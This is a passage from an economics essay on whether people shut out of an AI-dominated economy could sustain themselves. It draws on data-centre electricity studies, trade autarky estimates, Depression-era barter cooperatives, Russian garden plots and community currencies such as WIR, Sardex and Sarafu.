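Thompson and colleagues give rare earth minerals as an example of an input that could hold back growth whatever AI can do. They write that Restrepo's results would hold only if AI could replace materials, space and energy as well as labour.

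People may also end up with less of the inputs that investment can expand, such as equipment. In one of Trammell's examples, firms divide their capital between fully automated production and production in which people use equipment. If labour and equipment matter equally in the production that uses people, doubling the productivity of automated production cuts the equipment that people work with to a quarter and halves their wages, however much capital the economy has. Only the number of people is fixed in this example, and wages fall because firms move capital to where it earns more. Better tools for human workers could offset this, but somebody would have to find it worthwhile to design them.

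### Electricity bills so far

US data centres already compete with households for electricity. They used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, about 4.4% of the national total, according to a laboratory estimate in *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026), an article from the New Jersey State Policy Lab at Rutgers University. The effect on household electricity prices has been so small that researchers disagree about whether data centres have raised or lowered them.

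*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that the growth of data centres between 2019 and 2024 cut average household electricity prices by roughly 6%. The study was done for EPRI, a research institute that power companies help to fund. Data centres may choose places where electricity is already cheap, so the study uses the 1947 plan for the interstate highways to account for this. Telecom companies later laid fibre-optic cable along the highways, and data centres need fibre, so states with more planned highway attracted more of them for reasons that have little to do with today's electricity prices. The method is clever, but comparing states gives few observations, and highways could affect electricity prices in other ways, even though the study controls for population and economic activity.

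Other estimates point to small increases. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology working paper covering 2010 to 2024 estimates that data centres raised US residential power rates by 2.1% (EconoTimes, 2026, *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%*). Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania studied 42 utilities and estimated that data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour for households and $5.40 for industrial customers (Nordqvist, 2026, *Data centors had different effects on industrial and household power prices*). The household increase is about 1% of what American households now pay and about 4% of the rise in prices over the period. The Rutgers researchers compared household bills in 24 states from 2014 to 2024 and found no statistically significant effect at the level of whole utilities, where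 regulators set prices.

Electricity can get cheaper as demand grows because much of a grid's cost is fixed. New customers help pay for existing lines and power stations, and lasting demand encourages companies to build newer, cheaper plants. Regulators also base household prices on average costs, so families don't have to bid against data centres for each kilowatt-hour, as they would for land. Watten and colleagues warn that their result could weaken or reverse if slow permits or shortages of turbines and transformers stop supply from keeping up.

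That seems to have happened on the grid run by PJM, which covers all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia. PJM uses auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available in future years. The price per megawatt-day rose from $28.92 for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), and would have risen further in the next three auctions without a cap. PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the charges from the last four auctions to data centres (reported by BTW Media).

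The monitor also estimates that existing and forecast data centres accounted for $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9%, of PJM's wholesale price in 2026, as Utility Dive (2026) reports. A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more if its utility passed all of this on. Many won't pay that much because some buyers have their own power plants or long-term contracts, as PJM (2026) points out.

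Part of the money goes to owners who did nothing new to earn it. A Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas paper, also covered in the EconoTimes summary, estimates that data centres had raised US wholesale electricity prices by 6.9% by 2025. About half of the extra payments to generators would go to plants whose costs were already low enough to run at the old price. Their owners are like the landowner in the hectare example, whose field earns more because somebody else wants it.

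These studies are about electricity, and none measures the price of land. A rough calculation suggests why data centres have little effect on farmland overall, though they may affect prices near particular sites. Generating 176 terawatt-hours a year from solar panels would take about 200,000 hectares, or roughly 0.1% of American cropland. If that output doubled ten times, the panels would need as much land as all American cropland.

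## What people can produce without the main economy

A group that kept its land and electricity would still lose most of the specialisation that comes with a large market. Restrepo's proof assumes constant returns to scale, which leaves out this loss. A short formula from trade economics suggests how large it could be.

### The cost of ending trade

Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, show that in a whole class of trade models, only two numbers determine how much a foreign shock changes a country's real income. One is λ, the share of spending that goes to the country's own goods. The other is the trade elasticity, ε, which measures how strongly imports fall when trading gets more expensive. (The paper gives ε a negative sign. The formula below uses its size.) Ending trade altogether costs this share of real income:

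loss = 1 − λ^(1/ε)

The formula is easiest to derive if each country makes only one good. Let p be the price of the home good and P the price of the whole basket of home and foreign goods that people buy. People spend a share λ = (p/P)^(−ε) of their income on the home good, so they switch to foreign goods when the home good is expensive. Their income comes from selling the home good, so the number of baskets they can afford is proportional to p/P, which equals λ^(−1/ε). Without trade, the basket contains only the home good, so p/P is 1 and income falls to λ^(1/ε) of what it was with trade.

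Around 2000, Americans spent about 93% of their income on American goods (λ = 0.93). If ε is 5, ending all trade would cost them 1 − 0.93^(1/5), or about 1.4% of real income. A group that buys nine-tenths of what it uses from outside (λ = 0.1) would lose about 37%.

| Share spent on own goods (λ) | Loss if ε = 5 | Loss if ε = 2 | Loss if ε = 5 and materials are half of costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
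| 93% | 1.4% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 13% | 29% | 24% |
| 10% | 37% | 68% | 60% |
| 1% | 60% | 90% | 84% |

When ε is lower, the group's own goods are a poorer substitute for what it used to buy, so the loss is larger. The last column also accounts for imported inputs, since a baker who can't get outside flour or oven parts also bakes less bread. If materials make up half of all costs, the exponent in the formula doubles.

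A randomly chosen 1% of American workers would start near the bottom row, because they now buy only about 1% of what they use from one another. Under the formula, their loss would be 60%. If returns to scale were constant, the loss would be zero, but that assumption fits bakeries better than chip factories.

Even the last column is optimistic. The formula takes skills and equipment as given, but people who had to make their own ball bearings would first have to find someone who knew how. The loss would stay small for some years while people could still use tractors bought before the separation, then grow as the tractors wore out. The formula also assumes that no single good is essential, so it understates the harm to people such as diabetics who can no longer buy insulin.

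### Japan and the American embargo

The formula can be checked against two good historical cases of countries that had almost no foreign trade. Japan was nearly closed to foreign commerce until 1859, when outside powers forced it to open. Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, estimate that in 1851–53 the Japanese would have needed extra income of at most 8 to 9% of GDP to afford what they could have consumed with trade.

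With ε at 5, the formula gives a loss of 8% only if imports make up about a third of spending. Japan imported far less than that in its first years of open trade. Bernhofen and Brown later estimated the gains at about 7% of GDP, which they note is more than newer trade models predict.

The other case is the United States, which stopped its own ships from trading abroad between December 1807 and March 1809. Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, estimates that the embargo cost about 5% of the previous year's national product, at a time when exports and shipping earnings came to about 13% of it. The loss was smaller than the trade share because some trade continued and because American producers moved into goods that the country had been importing. If imports were also about 13% of spending, the formula gives a loss of 2.7%, roughly half of Irwin's figure. (An earlier draft by Irwin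 had the cost at 8%, so there is a fair amount of uncertainty in the estimate.)

So the formula seems to understate the loss, but the measured losses are still small. A country of millions can apparently do without foreign trade and stay nearly as well off. But the US had about seven million people in 1808 and Japan had over thirty million, and most of them lived off the land with tools that a village blacksmith could repair. Neither country depended on foreign machines, and the embargo ended before much equipment could wear out.

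### Seattle's woodcutters

A closer test came in the Great Depression, when hundreds of thousands of unemployed Americans tried to support themselves by barter. Tselos, in *The Organized Unemployed, Inc., of Minneapolis*, describes how factories stood idle for lack of orders and farmers let crops rot because prices were too low to cover the cost of harvesting. The unemployed could therefore trade their labour for things that owners couldn't sell.

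The first well-known group was the Unemployed Citizens' League, which started in West Seattle in July 1931. Its members cut wood in nearby forests, dug potatoes for a share of the crop and collected surplus fish from the salmon and halibut boats. They begged or borrowed the saws, trucks and petrol, according to *Northwest Unemployed Organize* (Brannin, 1932). Woodcutters kept part of what they cut, and the rest went to families with no one able to do the work. *The Unemployed Citizens League of Seattle* (B. C., 1931) reports that more people applied to cut wood than the League could take, presumably because trucks and tools were scarcer than workers.

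By June 1932 the League claimed 13,000 members with 44,000 dependents, according to Leab's history of the national movement, *Barter and Self-Help Groups 1932-33*. Brannin, who helped to found the League, puts its weekly turnover at 1,200 tons of wood, 100 tons of coal, 400 tons of foodstuffs and 300 tons of fruit. The foodstuffs and fruit would come to around 25 pounds a week for each member and dependent, close to a full diet by weight. The members are unlikely to have obtained all of this through their own work. In 1932 the League also joined a city commission in a relief organisation that worked with the county, according to the City of Seattle's *Unemployment and the WPA in Seattle*, so some of the food may have been public relief.

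The League's neighbourhood branches depended on outsiders for small but necessary things. *Self-Help Activists*, by Summer Kelly, compiles their activities from the League's newspaper. In six weeks of summer 1932, one branch brought in nearly 21 tons of fruit and vegetables using petrol that cost the county $1.28 per ton of produce, or about $27 in total. Without that petrol, fruit would have rotted on the trees. In October, another branch had serious trouble hauling wood because it had been waiting two weeks for the county to supply a 50-cent truck bearing. A third had 75 cords of cut wood in the forest, but the county would lend its trucks only in return for control over who got the wood.

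The county also appointed paid managers to run the League's food depots, and members at several branches stopped working in protest. Leab blames the League's collapse on Communists, who gained control and used it for their own political ends. Kelly's record suggests that control of the trucks and groceries mattered too, since members who depended on the county for petrol had little power to resist it.

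### The Oakland exchange

The Unemployed Exchange Association (UXA) of Oakland came much closer to a separate economy. *Living in the UXA* (Curl, 1983) tells its history, partly from interviews with Oser Price, who ran its manufacturing. About twenty people founded the UXA in July 1932 and began by offering neighbours home repairs in exchange for junk from basements and garages, which they mended and passed on. Members earned 100 points for an hour of any kind of work and could spend them on goods from the storeroom or services from other members.

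Within six months the UXA had 1,500 members. It set up a foundry, a machine shop and a soap factory, ran woodlots and ranches outside the city, and rebuilt eighteen trucks from scrap. At its peak it distributed forty tons of food a week. Members could also get medical and dental care for points, because the foundry traded metal castings to a supply company for medical and dental supplies.

Arranging the swaps was much of the work. At one typical meeting, a saw needed a new motor. One member knew of a motor, but its owner wanted a piano. Another had found a piano the group could have in exchange for digging out part of a cellar. The piano needed tuning, which one of the UXA's three piano tuners could do. With money, someone would have bought a motor. About twenty-five coordinators spent an evening each week on deals like this, and a smaller committee met four nights a week.

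Equal pay for every hour also caused problems. Some members worked as many hours as they could but got little done, so members accumulated more points than they could redeem for goods in the storeroom. The supply of unwanted goods also shrank as the neighbourhood's basements emptied.

Clark Kerr was studying the cooperatives for his doctorate when he and Taylor wrote *Whither Self-Help?* (1934). They praise the UXA for refusing donations, keeping exact accounts and asking politicians only to leave it alone. They report that many members had better dental care than ever before. The food was not as good, mainly because Oakland was far from the farms, but it improved once the group began to get surplus food from the government, which it insisted on paying for.

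### How many people, and what they earned

The largest groups were in southern California, where crops could be harvested all year round. In March 1932 an unemployed veteran in Compton arranged to pick vegetables for a share of the crop, and his neighbours soon joined him. Taylor and Kerr estimate that membership in Los Angeles County peaked about a year later at 75,000 families, roughly half of them active.

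Estimates of total membership in the self-help cooperatives vary widely, partly because some count families and others count people. Curl estimates that in spring 1933 they had at least 100,000 members in California and 50,000 elsewhere, and that more than half a million people took part over the following two years. In *The Present Status of the Self-Help Cooperatives*, Ryan (1934) suggests 200,000 people on the West Coast and another 200,000 in the rest of the country, but warns that any number could be far off. Nearly 13 million Americans were out of work in 1933, so even the larger estimates cover a small minority of the unemployed.

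Active families in Los Angeles got up to 50 or 75% of a minimum food budget, but the food included far too many carrots and oranges. According to Leab, a member who worked two days a week was entitled to a week's rations for their family, when food was available.

The only direct figure for earnings comes from a manager whom Taylor and Kerr interviewed. His men used to harvest vegetables in exchange for the rejects, which "made about five cents an hour". He had since switched to pressing local businesses for produce, so he had reason to make field work sound bad. Some families probably did better. If a family's minimum food budget was $5 a week and two eight-hour days of work covered half of it, the family would have earned about 16 cents an hour at shop prices.

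Public works paid more on either estimate. The lowest monthly wage on federal projects in Los Angeles was $55 (Coffey, 2023), or about 32 cents an hour even for a full 40-hour week. Workers could spend this money on anything.

### What they could not make

Ryan lists what the cooperatives could not get in exchange for labour and needed money to buy: meat, sugar, coffee, flour, petrol and oil, electricity, gas, water, coal, postage, rail transport, some machinery and everything imported. Seattle's coal and Oakland's ranches were partial exceptions. Leab describes a group that received hundreds of pairs of used shoes but couldn't afford to have them repaired. The Compton group made men's shirts from cement sacks and the inner fabric of tyres.

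Some of these goods, such as petrol, were too difficult for any small group to make. Others were simple to make, but their owners could still sell them for cash. Flour needs only a field and a mill, but the cooperatives had neither wheat land nor the money to buy grain. Wheat also stores well, so farmers could wait for a cash buyer, whereas a farmer with ripe tomatoes had to make a deal within the week.

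Ryan nevertheless calls the Compton members self-supporting, because they weren't on the relief rolls when federal aid began. But the Red Cross gave them flour, the county gave them sugar, milk, butter and coffee, and the city waived the tax on their building. Leab concludes that no group ever fully supported itself, and that most members of most groups stayed on relief. He thinks the groups' main achievement was protecting the morale and self-respect of people who had begun to feel useless.

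Taylor and Kerr draw a more hopeful conclusion from mostly the same facts. They argue that hand production and barter were signs of how poor the groups were, and that nobody should expect much output from people without machines. They add that railways and corporations also needed outside capital to get started. This is a fair point, and we can't tell from the cooperatives what the same people could have produced with good equipment, though their experience does show how hard it is to acquire equipment without something to sell.

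### Federal money

The federal government began making grants to the cooperatives in 1933. Leab puts the total at $3,157,613, which is about $6 for each of the half a million participants Curl reports, or less than three days' pay on the public works projects.

How the money was spent mattered more than the amount. The UXA got $5,000, mainly for transport, and $7,600 for a small sawmill, and recorded both as loans. In Los Angeles, federal and county grants worth $120,000 went on petrol and staple foods for a central association. Almost all units accepted these supplies, and those that did nearly always gave up their chance of a separate grant for tools. Members ate better, but Taylor and Kerr found that the units produced less than before and morale had fallen. When the Japanese farmers who had supplied many of the vegetables began to ask for more in return, units turned instead to businesses,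 officials and door-to-door begging.

The grants also came with conditions. Curl reports that officials held up San Jose's grant until the cooperative had dealt with its "radical faction". According to Ryan, merchants and manufacturers complained about subsidised competition, so the groups usually could not use public aid to make goods for the open market. Selling such goods would have been the obvious way to earn cash for petrol.

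The grants stopped in September 1935. When they resumed in 1938, new rules dealt with some of the earlier problems (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1939). Groups could sell on the open market if their prices did not undercut private firms unfairly. They could borrow equipment worth up to $50 for each month a member worked, and the government would pay the wages of key staff, partly because leaders kept leaving for paid jobs.

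Even supporters no longer expected the cooperatives to replace ordinary work. *Expansion of Self-Help Activities* (1939) proposed enrolling nearly a million people within two years at about $200 each. It assumed that most groups would offer part-time work to supplement private industry.

### Why people left

In 1935 the federal Works Progress Administration (WPA) began to offer unemployed people paid jobs on public projects. UXA members could not also belong to the WPA, and Price thought this caused the UXA to fail. Everybody needed some cash, and only 0.1% of the UXA's transactions had been in cash. As members left, the UXA could no longer deliver work it had promised, which gave the remaining members another reason to leave. The novelist Upton Sinclair unsuccessfully asked President Roosevelt to let work in a cooperative count as WPA hours.

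Younger members left when they found jobs, while older members whom employers no longer wanted tended to stay. At one point the median age in the UXA was 48, and some groups ran short of people who could do heavy work.

Pasha, in *The Self-Help Cooperative Movement in Los Angeles, 1931-1940*, explains the decline differently. Sinclair had based his 1934 campaign for governor of California on the cooperatives, proposing that the state take over idle farms and factories and let the unemployed run them. During the campaign the cooperatives became associated with communism, and liberal and conservative allies withdrew their support. Both explanations can be true, since Price was describing the loss of workers and Pasha the loss of donors and political allies. But some groups had faded before either event. Leab dates much of the decline to the first relief measures of 1933, and groups that distributed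 goods according to need were generally the ones that disappeared as public relief grew.

The loss of members says little about whether a separate economy could last if people had nowhere else to go. In the exclusion scenario there would be no public jobs to leave for, and the young would have to stay with the old. (Relief payments may have drawn people away from Argentina's barter clubs in a similar way.)

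In other respects the Depression was an easier setting. Farmers needed people to harvest their crops, and farmland was cheap because the whole economy was in a slump. In an AI-dominated economy, robots could pick the fruit, and the owner of an idle sawmill could probably sell it. A very rich economy might throw away more useful junk than Oakland did in 1932, which would help for a while. But the Los Angeles groups lived mostly by trading their labour to outsiders for vegetables. People whose labour no outsider wants would have to grow the vegetables themselves.

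### Russian potatoes

Millions of Russian families grew their own food in the 1990s, after the Soviet economy broke up. Wages often arrived months late and inflation had wiped out savings, but many households had a plot of land. By the end of the decade, according to official statistics, household plots took up a small fraction of the country's farmland but produced roughly nine-tenths of its potatoes and about half of its farm output by value.

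The second figure makes the plots look more productive than they were. Much of the increase in their share came from the collapse of production on the large former state and collective farms. Families also chose crops that suited hand labour, while the large farms went on growing most of the grain.

A typical city dweller's plot measured 600 square metres. Planted entirely with potatoes, at a yield of about a kilogram per square metre, it would produce 600 kilograms, or around half the calories one adult needs in a year. City gardens could therefore help a family through a bad winter but not replace its other food. Village plots were several times larger, and many villagers also kept a cow or a pig. The large farms where they worked often supplied feed and ploughing.

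The Los Angeles groups depended on other people's fields for their vegetables, whereas the Russian households could grow their own. But the households did not have to make their own boots or medicines. Most still had a job or a pension, even if the money came late, and used it to buy bread, fuel and clothes. Their gardening is good evidence that ordinary people with secure land can grow much of their own food by hand, but weak evidence about a separate economy, because they still relied on the main economy for nearly everything else.

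## How community currencies and barter exchanges work

In the Oakland exchange's search for a saw motor, everyone involved had something that somebody else wanted, but no two of them could swap directly. Stodder (2009), in *Complementary Credit Networks and Macro-Economic Stability*, shows that this problem can arise with only three traders. Suppose a baker needs a shelf, a carpenter needs a tap mended and a plumber needs bread. The carpenter could build the baker's shelf but doesn't want bread in return, and the other two pairs have the same problem.

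Money solves this if someone has some. The plumber can spend $10 on bread, the baker can spend the same $10 on a shelf, and the carpenter can use it to pay the plumber for the tap. If none of them has $10, or the one who has it is afraid to spend it, all three stay idle. People shut out of an AI-dominated economy could easily end up in this position once they had spent their dollars on machine-made goods.

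A community currency is meant to let such people trade anyway. The main designs are mutual credit, notes in limited supply, and notes backed by national currency.

### A ledger, a printing press and a deposit

Mutual credit is a ledger in which each sale credits the seller and debits the buyer. Everyone starts at zero.

| | Baker | Plumber | Carpenter | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plumber buys bread for 10 | +10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
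| Carpenter has a tap mended for 10 | +10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Baker buys a shelf for 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody needed money to start trading. The first sale created 10 credits and the last one cancelled them, so the money supply grew and shrank with the amount of trade. After the first sale, the plumber owed 10 credits' worth of work to the membership as a whole, not to the baker. The baker could therefore collect from the carpenter, who had never bought bread.

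Alternatively, a committee can print notes and decide how many to issue. A single 10-unit note, given to the plumber, pays for the same three trades. But if the baker puts the note in a drawer, the carpenter can't pay the plumber and trade stops. With mutual credit, the carpenter could have hired the plumber anyway by going to −10. A committee that prints notes has to guess how many people will keep in drawers, and it may be tempted to print too many. (Argentina's barter clubs, by far the largest experiment of this sort, used printed notes.)

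With a backed currency, a plumber hands over $10 and receives a note worth $10. The issuer keeps the dollars in a bank and returns them to anyone who brings the note back. This makes the notes easy to trust, but the plumber must already have $10. A backed currency changes where people spend their money without giving them more of it, so a group with no outside income could do very little with it.

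### Defaults, idle balances and demurrage

If the plumber leaves town with a balance of −10, the baker's 10 credits stay on the ledger, but nobody has to earn them back. In a group with 100 credits outstanding, members still hold 100, but the members still in debt owe only 90 credits' worth of work. Unless the group covers the gap with a fee, the credits gradually become harder to spend.

Groups therefore limit how far each member can go into debt. The limit must be high enough for the plumber to buy bread, but low enough that members aren't tempted to leave without paying. Banks that run such ledgers can also ask for security, such as a mortgage.

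A popular seller has the opposite problem. If everyone wants bread, the baker may reach +500 and find nothing worth 500 to buy. Because balances have to add up to zero, the other members together owe 500, and they can't all get back to zero until the baker spends those credits. Some groups therefore also cap how much a member can hold. TEM, a currency in the Greek city of Volos, let members owe up to 300 units and hold up to 1,200.

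The baker often has too many credits because a bakery can't buy what it needs with them. Suppose a loaf sells for 10, of which 6 covers flour and fuel, and the miller and the power company accept only national money. The baker then loses cash whenever a customer pays more than 4 of the price in credits. Many schemes therefore let members charge partly in each currency. In Switzerland's WIR, described below, members typically commit to taking half of any payment up to 2,000 francs in WIR, according to the Veblen Institute's *Currency pluralism and economic stability* (2011).

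Another remedy is demurrage, a fee on holding money. The economist Silvio Gesell borrowed the word from shipping, where it means a charge for delay. At 1% a month, a baker with 500 credits loses 5 in the first month, which gives her a reason to spend them sooner. This works well if people are holding money out of caution. If they are holding it because there is nothing useful to buy, the fee only gives the baker a reason to stop selling bread for credits.

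### Babysitters on Capitol Hill

A babysitting cooperative in Washington, DC, is an unusually clear example of trade stopping for lack of money. Joan and Richard Sweeney, former members, described it in a 1977 article. About 150 families looked after each other's children and paid in scrip, one piece per half hour. New members received 20 hours' worth and had to return the same amount when they left.

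The cooperative also collected dues in scrip, and for a time it collected more than it spent. Families began to feel short of scrip, so they stayed home and offered to babysit to build up a reserve. But a couple could earn scrip by babysitting only when another couple went out, so babysitting declined even though the parents were as capable as ever and still wanted evenings out.

The cooperative first required everybody to go out at least once every six months, which did little good. Then it gave each member 10 more hours of scrip, and families started going out again. But it also began giving new members 30 hours while asking for only 20 back when they left, so the amount of scrip kept growing. Eventually there was too much, and couples who wanted to go out couldn't find a sitter.

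The babysitting cooperative is a good model of the money problem because it had no other problems. Babysitting takes no flour, fuel or land beyond what the families already had. For the same reason, the cooperative's success is weak evidence of whether a group could feed itself.

### Wörgl's stamped notes

Wörgl, an Austrian town of about 4,000 people, tried demurrage in July 1932. Many residents had lost their jobs, and many owed local taxes. The mayor, Michael Unterguggenberger, issued notes of 1, 5 and 10 schillings and paid workers with them to repair streets and build a bridge. A note kept its value only if the holder bought a stamp each month for 1% of its face value. Shops accepted the notes, largely because people could pay their taxes with them.

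The town held an equal sum of ordinary schillings at a local savings bank, so the notes added no new money at the start. On average, about 5,500 schillings' worth of notes was in circulation, or a little over one schilling per resident. The notes came back to the town hall quickly as people paid their tax arrears, and the town spent them again on more work.

Accounts of Wörgl usually report that unemployment fell there while it rose in the rest of Austria. That may well be true, but the experiment took place in only one town and lasted little more than a year. The fee, the public works and the collection of old taxes also all started together, so we can't tell how much the fee contributed. Other towns wanted to copy the scheme, but the Austrian central bank objected that only it could issue notes, and Wörgl had to withdraw its own in September 1933.

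### Switzerland's WIR

The longest record comes from WIR, which Swiss businesses founded in 1934, influenced by Gesell's ideas. A bank runs it as a mutual credit system. One WIR has the nominal value of one Swiss franc, but the bank doesn't exchange it for francs. WIR dropped its holding fee (demurrage) in 1948, when it had 814 members and a yearly turnover of 1.1 million francs. By 1993 it had over 76,000 members and a turnover of 2.5 billion francs, so a currency can evidently grow without such a fee.

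Stodder used yearly figures from 1948 to 2003 to test whether businesses turn to WIR when francs are scarce. His statistical model separates long-run growth, in which WIR and the Swiss economy expand together, from short-run movements. In the main version, when GDP growth is one percentage point higher, growth in WIR turnover tends to be about 0.75 points lower the following year. Turnover also tends to increase after unemployment rises. Stodder's explanation is that a firm short of cash can still buy from other members on credit, and those members can immediately spend what they receive.

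The explanation makes sense, but the evidence for it is weaker than people who cite it tend to suggest. In the same regressions, GDP growth from two years earlier has a positive effect that offsets most of the negative one and in one version exceeds it. Some tests also indicate that the model leaves a pattern in the data unexplained. Using more detailed data, Stodder and Lietaer (2016), in *The Macro-Stability of Swiss WIR-Bank Credits*, again find that firms use WIR more in recessions, with larger firms holding bigger balances and smaller firms spending theirs faster.

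If the finding is right, members go back to francs when they can get them, which is awkward for advocates of local money. WIR buys less than francs do. Stodder looked up 20 used cars on the WIR website and found that they cost 47% more on average than the same models in Britain, although Swiss car prices were generally low by European standards. Until 1973, members could sell unwanted WIR for a smaller sum in francs. The bank then banned such sales, which presumably left some members stuck with balances they didn't want.

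WIR has shrunk a great deal since Stodder's data ended. Members held 784 million in WIR in 2003. They held 385 million at the end of 2024 and 352 million a year later, according to Bank WIR's *Starkes Zinsergebnis, starke VIAC-Ergebnisse* (2026). In June 2026 they held 344 million, which was 7% of all customer deposits at the bank, according to its half-year accounts (Bank WIR, 2026). The other deposits were in ordinary francs. The bank did business only in WIR until 2000, according to its customer magazine (Bank WIR, 2025), and nearly all its growth now comes from conventional banking.

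The same accounts show that the money is backed mainly by property, with mortgages making up 83% of the 423 million that the bank had lent in WIR. Bank WIR's *Finanzbericht Geschäftsjahr 2025* states that the bank lends without security only in exceptional cases. Requiring security protects the ledger against defaults, but it also means that most WIR credit goes to people who own property, which many people in the exclusion scenario would not.

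### Sardex in Sardinia

Sardex is a mutual credit system that began in 2009, when Sardinian firms were struggling to get bank credit. One Sardex is worth one euro, and firms can pay part of their employees' wages in Sardex. *Imitation and Heterogeneity Shape the Resilience of Community Currency Networks* (Ancona, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) analysed every transaction from 2022 to 2024. In 2024, 13,704 users spent €55.7 million, down from €61.7 million the year before.

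Businesses accounted for 85% of the spending, at around €10,000 each. Employees spent an average of about €2,270 in the year, a useful supplement to a wage but far too little to live on. Spending from the 6,170 consumer accounts averaged €29 each.

The data also show users buying from one another in circles, like the baker, the carpenter and the plumber. About 3,700 users belonged to at least one circle of three, in which each bought from the next at some point during 2024. Longer circles were far more common. Nearly 97% of spending took place within a core of users who were all connected through chains of purchases, so a credit spent by any of them could in principle return to them. This is good evidence that mutual credit can work among thousands of strangers.

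However, the network shrank from about 14,100 users in 2022 to 10,300 in 2024, excluding a few provider accounts that mainly pay credits out to others. The company that operates Sardex also got into financial trouble, which can happen even when the credit ledger balances, because the company has bills to pay in euros. It reached a settlement with its creditors and adopted a recovery plan, according to its financial adviser in Crowe's *Sardex relaunches the fintech challenge* (2026).

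### A controlled trial in Nairobi

Sarafu, in Kenya, is probably the only community currency to have been studied in a randomised trial. The Grassroots Economics Foundation, a Kenyan charity, issued Sarafu as digital tokens that people could send from basic mobile phones. One Sarafu was nominally worth one shilling, new users got 400 for free, and a holding fee encouraged them to spend. *Circulation of a digital community currency* (2022) reports 293.7 million Sarafu of trade among around 40,000 users from January 2020 to June 2021, or roughly $66 per user over the whole period.

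In the trial, 389 active users in Nairobi each received 400 extra Sarafu a week for three weeks in late 2020, and 402 similar users received none (Mqamelo, 2022, *Community Currencies as Crisis Response*). The 1,200 Sarafu were worth about $11 at the exchange rate, or $29 after adjusting for Kenya's lower prices. Two months later, in the same adjusted dollars, recipients were spending $16 a month more in Sarafu than the control group and held balances $94 higher.

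The study presents these figures as overall effects, but its equation has a separate term for women, so they are the effects on men. For women, who made up 52% of recipients, the effect on balances was only about $8 and the effect on monthly spending was negative. The study also measures only trade in Sarafu, so if a man bought his maize with tokens instead of shillings, it would record an increase even though he ate no more than before.

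Spending also rose steeply in the control group. The average increase was 8.3 times the size of the transfer for recipients and 6.7 times for people who got nothing. Mqamelo thinks this is because the money spread through trade to people outside the treatment group. The rise could equally be due to people spending more around Christmas, or to Sarafu growing anyway. The trial shows that giving people tokens leads some of them to trade more in tokens, but it doesn't show whether they became better off.

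Sarafu still exists in a different form. *2025 Sarafu Network*, published in the foundation's newsletter, grassecon, describes a system in which users issue their own vouchers for future goods or work and exchange them through shared pools. This is closer to mutual credit than the free tokens were.

### Greece and Britain

Greece had several community currencies and exchange networks by 2010, the year its debt crisis broke out. A time bank in Athens, where an hour of anyone's work earned an hour of someone else's, had been running since 2006. Ovolos, based in Patras, had more than 4,800 users in July 2010, a few months after its launch, but only some of them were trading, as Sotiropoulou (2010) notes in *How Environmental Awareness Can Be Practical and Funny While Puzzling Economists*.

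It is unclear how much the crisis contributed to the growth of these networks. *Economic Activity Without Official Currency in Greece* (Sotiropoulou, 2012) compared membership with the rise in unemployment between 2008 and 2010, but the results were inconclusive. The comparison ends before the worst years of Greek unemployment, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect later. Many networks also had aims that had little to do with lost income, such as preserving traditional seeds or giving away old clothes.

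In Britain, members of local exchange trading schemes (LETS) used mutual credit for things like gardening, childcare and home repairs. The geographer Colin Williams and his colleagues surveyed the schemes at the end of the 1990s and estimated that there were about 300, with 22,000 members and a yearly turnover equivalent to £1.4 million in total. That is around £64 per member, perhaps one or two days' work a year at the wages of the time. Some schemes still run, though most have closed.

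The Bristol Pound, launched in 2012, was backed one-for-one by sterling held at a credit union. People could pay local taxes with it, and the mayor took his salary in it. Even with this support, only about £700,000 was in circulation in 2015, or £1.60 per resident. The electronic accounts closed in 2020 and the notes expired the following year. Users generally had sterling already, so the Bristol Pound let them do little that they couldn't do before.

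### How small they are

The table compares yearly trade in the currencies with the GDP of the surrounding economy. This comparison somewhat overstates the currencies' importance, because GDP counts only the value added at each stage of production, whereas the trade figures count a plank when a carpenter buys it and again when someone buys the shelf made from it.

| Currency | Trade | Share of surrounding GDP | In 2026 |
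| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WIR | 1.43 billion francs (2013) | About 0.2% | Running, with balances still falling |
| Sardex | €55.7 million (2024) | About 0.14% of Sardinia's | Running, after a debt settlement |
| Sarafu | About $2.6 million (January 2020 to June 2021) | About 0.002% | Running, with a new design |
| British LETS | £1.4 million (late 1990s) | About 0.0001% | A few schemes left |

(Mqamelo puts WIR's trade in 2013 at between 1 and 2% of Swiss GDP, but GDP was around 650 billion francs that year, so this is several times too high.)

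These shares don't show how much people would use a community currency if they had no alternative. Nearly everyone in Switzerland can earn francs and spend them anywhere in the country. People without any national money would have much more reason to use credits, and wouldn't drop them when the economy next boomed. But the small shares mean no existing scheme has come close to supplying most of what its members consume. The largest schemes are mainly for businesses, which buy their materials in the wider economy and sell to customers who earn ordinary wages.

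### What credits can buy

Suppose a group of 100 people owns 20 hectares, each of which yields 12 units of food a year if someone works it. Half the land lies idle because the members who could farm it have no money to buy other members' spare seed. Mutual credit can fix this by letting the farmers buy the seed on credit and repay the debt with part of the harvest. Output then doubles from 120 units a year to 240. If a person needs 8 units a year to live on, the land now feeds 30 people instead of 15.

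Issuing more credits wouldn't feed the other 70. Once all the land is in use, doubling everybody's balance would mostly double the price of food. Members can still trade haircuts and roof repairs, and more workers per hectare might raise the yield somewhat, but to feed everyone the group needs more land or better tools.

Credits are claims on the members' work, so they won't buy land or pumps from outsiders who have no use for that work.

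Inside the group, though, the money problem is probably easier to solve than ever. Software can now keep the ledger and do the matching that took up the Oakland coordinators' evenings, at almost no cost. Kenyans without smartphones have traded tokens by typing short codes.

To persuade schools, shops and farmers to accept Sarafu, Grassroots Economics and its donors offered them water tanks, refrigerators and maize mills. The foundation could issue the tokens itself, but somebody had to buy the machines with ordinary money.

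## The Argentine barter clubs, 1995 to the present

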